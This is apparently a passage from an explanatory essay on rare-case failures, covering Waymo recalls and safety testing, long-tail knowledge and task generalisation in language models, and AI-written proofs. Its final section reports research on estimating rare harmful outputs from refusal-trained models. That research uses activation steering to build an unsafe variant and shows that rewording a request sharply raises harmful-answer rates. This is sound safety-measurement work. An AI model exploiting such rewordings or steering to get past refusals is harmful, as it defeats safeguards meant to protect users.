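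The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Whether rarity is to blame

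The public documents do not establish that a lack of training examples caused these faults. They do not specify whether the faults lay in a neural network, a hand-written rule, a map or the company's operations, and the 2025 school-bus report and the June freeway report both leave the space for the cause blank. The table sets out what the documents do describe.

| Failure | Description | Where the fault may lie |
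|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Too many requests for confirmation at once | Operations |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions triggered an older feature | Prediction, decision-making or both |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Operations, and perhaps perception, since the car had to ask |
| Ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs for planned works | Perception, maps or operations |
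| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Cars put other hazards first, or did not recognise the works | Decision-making or perception |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The software could let a car slow down and then drive into the water | Decision-making, or judging the depth |

The last row comes from a recall of 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car met an impassable flood on 20 April on a road with a 40 mph limit. In a letter, NHTSA (2026) describes the fault as slowing and then driving into standing water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which keeps the cars away from floods but doesn't make them better at handling them.

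Stopped school buses and roadworks are uncommon per mile, but a large fleet meets them constantly. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), a fleet driving four million miles a week would have 400 such encounters every week in term time. These would provide plenty of training examples, but they would have little influence on the average loss unless the company gave them more weight.

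The timing also suggests that a shortage of examples did not cause the first school-bus failures. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, after its cars had driven more than 100 million miles. A lack of data should have caused more trouble early on and less as the cars drove more. NHTSA suspects there were earlier incidents, which casts some doubt on Waymo's account, but a faulty interaction between two parts of the software explains the sudden increase better than a lack of data does.

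The evidence on the freeway closures is more mixed. The 13 entries listed in the June filing happened on only three dates, seven of them on a single day. All the cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next probably will too. Roadworks are common, but a particular arrangement of cones, signs and moving traffic may be new even to a large fleet, much as the Dubai storm was an unfamiliar combination of familiar ingredients. However, according to the filing, the cars also gave other hazards priority over construction zones, and a wrongly set priority could produce the same cluster regardless of the amount of training data.

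The police manoeuvre on Highway 280 is the best candidate for a truly unfamiliar situation. In a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes being confused by a first encounter with one, but slowing down and staying behind the police. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people work out each other's intentions when no written rule applies. This fits the incident well, though it is not known whether Waymo's training data included traffic breaks.

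### Why testing by mileage is slow

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher takes

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

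To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers, and more if they are safer.

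These distances are easier to reach than they were in 2016. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost the distance in the first calculation, and at four million miles a week it could drive another 275 million in about 16 months. At that rate, 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years. Less serious crashes happen more often, so the comparisons of airbag and injury crashes are already informative.

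The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo regularly changes their software. The 100 million miles driven before the August 2025 release could not reveal a fault that the release introduced. Strictly speaking, the mileage count restarts at zero with every new version, although most of the behaviour usually carries over from the previous one.

A good average also doesn't establish much about any one situation. Suppose the fleet meets a closed freeway lane once in 10,000 miles, again an invented figure. Showing that it enters fewer than one in 1,000 of these lanes would take 3,000 encounters without a mistake, or 30 million miles. At the fleet's current mileage, that is more than seven weeks of driving without a software update. Repeated encounters with the same closure on the same night are not independent, so they count for much less than the same number of independent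 ones.

### Searching for and simulating unusual scenes

Companies therefore search their recordings for unusual scenes and test new software on them. In October 2025, researchers at Waymo published WOD-E2E, a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, selected for situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. A random sample would need at least 40,000 hours of driving to contain as many hours of such situations. Several ways of driving may be good in these scenes, so the benchmark compares a network's planned path with paths that human raters have scored, rather than just measuring its distance from the original driver's path. But a search can find only situations the fleet has already recorded, and its results depend on what the searchers consider unusual.

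The simplest simulations replay a recorded drive with new software in control, which requires a model of how the other road users would have reacted. Developers can also change the scene, for example by moving the cones or adding a pedestrian, and can make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road. They then correct the failure rate for the added danger, as Lancelin and colleagues did with their copied heatwaves. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that concentrating on the critical moments made safety tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The resulting failure rate can be no more accurate than the simulator's model of how people drive.

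In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a network built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates artificial camera and laser-sensor data. Developers can use it to generate scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Like StormGen's artificial storms, these scenes are useful only for testing, and a generated elephant may not behave like a real one.

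Waymo has not published evidence of how many failures these methods prevent on the road. The recalls suggest that the methods miss some. The 2025 recall report says that the school-bus update went out after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests, and most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the update. A simulation of the car alone could hardly have predicted the 12 January incident, because the car stopped correctly and a person in Michigan made the mistake. Predicting the jams in San Francisco would have required simulating the whole fleet together with the queue of requests and the people answering them.

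## Language models on rare facts, rare tasks and new problems

A language model learns from much of the text people have put online, whereas robotaxi companies learn mainly from the roads their cars have driven. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, more recently, to solve problems.

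Language models train on a vast amount of text, but it still has gaps because it covers subjects very unevenly. A few subjects fill millions of pages, while most appear in only a handful of documents or just one. Collecting more text adds examples of the rare subjects, but also introduces even rarer ones.

### Why a learner has to memorise rare cases

Many collections of text and images roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what such a long tail demands of a learner. Each class in the model is a mixture of subtypes, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, and the learner often cannot label a subtype correctly until it has seen an example. Feldman measures how far a network has memorised example i by

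P(correct on i after training on all the data) − P(correct on i after training on all the data except i).

A value near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because the example was in the training set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner has 10,000 examples and that there are two sorts of rare subtype.

| | Atypical subtypes | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subtypes | 100 | 10,000 |
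| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Subtypes seen exactly once | about 37 | about 99 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising those | 0.37 points | 0.01 points |

Nearly all the gain comes from 37 examples. But a learner that has seen a subtype only once cannot tell whether it is atypical or an outlier, so it has to memorise all 136 examples to include those 37. About 37 other atypical subtypes never appear in the sample, so memorisation cannot help with them.

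Feldman proved a general version of this. Let τ₁ be the average true frequency of a subtype that appears exactly once in the training data. A learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least τ₁ for every example of such a subtype that it gets wrong. With 50,000 subtypes that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their subtype, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses roughly 7 points of accuracy. Some training methods lose accuracy because they limit the influence of any single example to protect privacy. Feldman cites a network for reading house numbers that scored 82.7% with such protection and 92.8% without it. The theory also predicts that rare groups lose more accuracy than common ones.

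The argument assumes that memorising one example helps with others of the same subtype. On Waterbirds this held only weakly, since the standard network fitted all 56 waterbirds on land but still misclassified 40% of new ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof of the same kind but says it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets. The argument for memorisation applies most naturally to facts such as a minor poet's birthplace, which a model can't work out from a general rule and must have seen in its training data.

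### Facts that few documents mention

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on how often the relevant fact appears in its training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose training text is public. Its accuracy was 25% on questions with about 10 such documents and above 55% on those with about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, much like the frequency law for visual concepts in CLIP models.

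The document count is crude, since in a check of 300 questions only 33% of the documents contained enough information for an answer and another 27% contained something relevant. People given the relevant text did best on the questions about obscure subjects, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had also done badly on those. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why the drop in accuracy depended so strongly on the number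 of documents removed.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 10^15.) Collecting text from other sources would not help much either, because the same facts tend to be rare there too. The rank correlations between the counts of relevant documents in five text collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

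The estimate assumed that only the size of the model would change, but developers have since adopted an approach the paper recommended, which is to let models look things up. When a search program added three paragraphs from Wikipedia to each question, accuracy rose for both common and rare facts, and most for rare ones. Such searches are now routine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web browsing among that model's main strengths. Finding and reading the right page is easier than remembering a rare fact, but it fails if no such page exists or the search misses it. The search program that Kandpal and colleagues used was slightly worse at finding rare facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge as persistent, although larger models have improved average performance.

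### Common and rare versions of one task

Looking up a fact does not help with a task that requires a procedure. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader decodes it by counting back the same number. Someone who can do this for shifts of one and three can also do it for a shift of two. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, although the instructions stated the shift and included an example.

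The difference is that people write about some shifts far more than others. A shift of one is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored more than 3% only on these three shifts. McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of other tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
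| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin (add "ay" to words) | 39% | The same with "uv" | 13% |
| Calculate | 9/5 of x, plus 32 | 33% | 7/5 of x, plus 31 | 0% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web is full of worked examples.

The likelihood of the *answer* mattered too. GPT-4 put a scrambled list of words into reverse order correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. Bayes' rule suggests why. When a model decodes a cipher, the probability of a sentence given the coded letters is proportional to

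P(letters | sentence) · P(sentence).

If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every sentence but one, and the second would not matter. Suppose instead that its imprecise decoding favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. The model will then rate the wrong one 10 times as likely. On one test item with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Its answer is fluent but unrelated to the input, much as image networks tend towards a familiar answer when the input is unusual.

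A year later, the same researchers tested o1, the first OpenAI model trained specifically to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. Some of the gap returned on harder material, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter, where o1 was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On some rare tasks it also generated far more tokens before answering than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same. The effect of likely answers was more persistent, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

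The GPT-4 scores are now out of date, and the o1 scores come from a September 2024 preview version. A model that can write and run a short program can decode a shift cipher with any shift, however rare, which is close to a remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggested. Their advice about testing has lasted better. A model that decodes one shift may have succeeded only because that shift was common in its training text, so its success doesn't show a general skill as a person's would.

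### Controlled tests with an artificial alphabet

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text. In one of these, 13 is by far the most common shift for a shift cipher, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that its training data may have differed from the public text.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training models from scratch on data they made themselves. The data consisted of short strings of letters, transformed by two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate string before the answer.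 This imitates "chain of thought", the worked steps that language models write before answering.

On combinations from training, the models got every problem completely right. The table shows what happened when one combination was missing.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate steps right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters–letters, letters–rotate, rotate–letters | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
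| Letters–rotate, rotate–letters, rotate–rotate | Letters–letters | 100% | 0.01% |
| Letters–rotate | Rotate–letters | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model began correctly and then continued as in a combination from its training data. In the third row, it applied the operations in the order used in training. This made the intermediate string wrong, but the answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Such mismatches, where correct steps precede a wrong answer or wrong steps a correct one, are good evidence that these models were reproducing patterns from training.

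Changes in length and format caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until the length was four. Inserting a meaningless token into a problem hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem based on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. Like other bounds of this type, it does not limit the error on a combination that never occurs in training, so the evidence for their account has to come from the experiments.

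Results from small models may not apply to large ones, so Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and further trained two existing ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the artificial data. All of them behaved similarly. Model size, up to 14 billion parameters, therefore does not seem to explain the results, but the narrowness of the data may. A model that has only seen three combinations of two operations can fit them by learning three separate tasks, and nothing in the data favours treating the operations as parts that can be combined freely. The red pixel example has the same problem. A large model's training text contains many thousands of procedures in many combinations, so it favours the general rule much more strongly.

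Another of their results supports this conclusion. The models quickly learned the missing combination in further training, even when examples of it made up only about 1.5 in 10,000 of the total. The networks had been able to represent the combination all along. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

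### Proofs that nobody had written

Language models have written proofs that no human had worked out, which suggests they can do more than repeat familiar patterns. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP. This had been a central open problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s.

The problem concerns two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, which makes 3,628,800 products for a table of ten by ten. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a polynomial in the size n. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Computational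 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof establishes a minimum number of operations of

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c.

Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k · log n), so the formula corresponds to n raised to a power k that keeps growing with n, though very slowly. With c = 1 and a base-2 logarithm, k would be 2 at n = 256 and reach 3 only at about n = 134 million. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that Anthropic had released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis shortly before.

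Earlier tests of generalisation left doubt about what the training data contained. CLIP, for example, did well on sketches partly because it had seen millions of drawings. The VP ≠ VNP result leaves no such doubt, because nobody had a proof to put on the web. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the result goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. High benchmark scores also suggest that models can generalise, though they are weaker evidence because developers can train on similar tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

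These results refute the strong claim that networks cannot correctly solve problems unlike any with a known solution. The results are hard to explain, but there are at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is recombination. A long proof can be new as a whole even if each step is of a kind found in thousands of published proofs. Similarly, GraphCast could forecast unprecedented rain in Dubai from storms elsewhere in its training data. According to the Chinese report, the two proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps. Two models trained on the same literature would likely produce some overlap, but this is weak evidence because a problem may have only a few workable approaches. Gur's remark suggests that recombination, if that is the explanation, can produce results far from the training examples.

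Another is training against automatic checkers. Lean, a program that both companies used for these proofs, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A developer can have a model attempt many problems, let a checker accept or reject each attempt, and train the model to make accepted attempts more likely. The accepted attempts are new data that no person wrote, so this training extends the training distribution beyond what people have written. Hospitals can't extend their X-ray data in this way.

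The third is long search. If a model finds a valid argument in only one of every 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 30,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. The search helps only if something can identify a valid attempt among the thousands of failures, as Lean can. A doctor has no such check, so 10,000 diagnoses from a network would not help even if one of them were right. A proof found by search also fits the criterion of Rocha and colleagues, because a checked proof is exact even if the network that found it is not.

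Outsiders cannot yet measure how much each reason contributed, because Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude. The famous proofs are also a sample selected for success, so they show that a model can solve such problems but not how often it does. In August 2026, the same Chinese site ran a headline saying that Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis had failed.

### What "out of distribution" means for such models

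Whether a proof of VP ≠ VNP is out of distribution depends on how one describes it. It consists of familiar symbols and kinds of sentence, but it had no precedent as an answer to that question. Nearly every long text is new word for word, just as nearly every photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training images, so a definition based on that kind of novelty would count almost everything as out of distribution.

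The ratio ρ from the theory of Aaronson, Lee and Li gives a more useful test in principle, because it compares how often each kind of event occurs in training and in use. To apply it, one has to choose the kinds of event and know how often each occurs in training. The choice is easy for a shift cipher, but for a proof one could count theorems, techniques or single steps, and get a different answer each time. Companies rarely disclose the training data needed to measure the frequencies. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues could only estimate document counts for GPT-3, by scaling up counts from a public collection. Zhao and colleagues list the same obstacle among their limitations.

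Because the training data are undisclosed, it is hard to refute either a sceptic who attributes a model's success to similar examples in the data or an enthusiast who says the model went beyond them. Predictions made before a model is tested are more informative. McCoy and colleagues predicted from counts in public text that GPT-4 would do worse on rare ciphers, and it did. Another prediction is that, if automatic checking accounts for much of models' success in mathematics, they should do less well on research tasks where no program can recognise a good answer, such as deciding which of a study's findings matter most.

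### Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

Besides failing on rare inputs, a language model can fail only occasionally on the same input, because it normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. If a chatbot's answer is harmful one time in 10,000, hundreds of tests can easily miss the problem, as NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) points out. The chatbot would have a 97% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but if people sent it a million such requests a day, it would give about 100 harmful answers.

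Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how common such hidden failures are. They put 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They used no tricks to get around the refusals. The table compares a single answer to each request, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

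| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and over so many samples even rare errors could distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged far fewer of that model's answers, at most about one in 50,000. Unless the judge was far less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, most of those it flagged were probably harmful.

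Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the same reweighting that corrects a biased training set. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for having done so:

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model give to answer xᵢ, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

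Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (100/500) · (1/2,000), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

To make the unsafe version, the researchers record the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the network's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more likely, and the size of the multiple controls by how much. If they add too much, the unsafe model writes harmful answers that the original would practically never produce, and the weights become erratic, as they did for Cortes and colleagues. Angell and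 colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model the rest. They choose the settings by a search on a tenth of the requests. Blending also guarantees overlap, which is needed here as well because the estimate will miss any harmful answer that the original could produce but the unsafe model could not.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, on small sets of leading questions, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

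Because these estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could also study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for a rewording with the same meaning. The highest of 25 estimates is probably somewhat too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A safety test that uses only one wording can therefore misjudge the risk from another wording by a factor of a million.

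A developer wants to know the risk for requests that nobody has tested. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of requests exceed the limit, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new requests will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they had divided the rewordings at random, so both parts came from the same distribution, and many requests had rewordings in both. This resembles testing a network on new tissue patches from slides already used to train it. The result does not show that the forecast would hold if users began to ask for different things.

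The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that outsiders can only query. Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer a single message without reasoning first. They describe how to extend the calculation to reasoning models and to longer conversations, but have not yet tried either. Longer conversations would require a second model to simulate the user.
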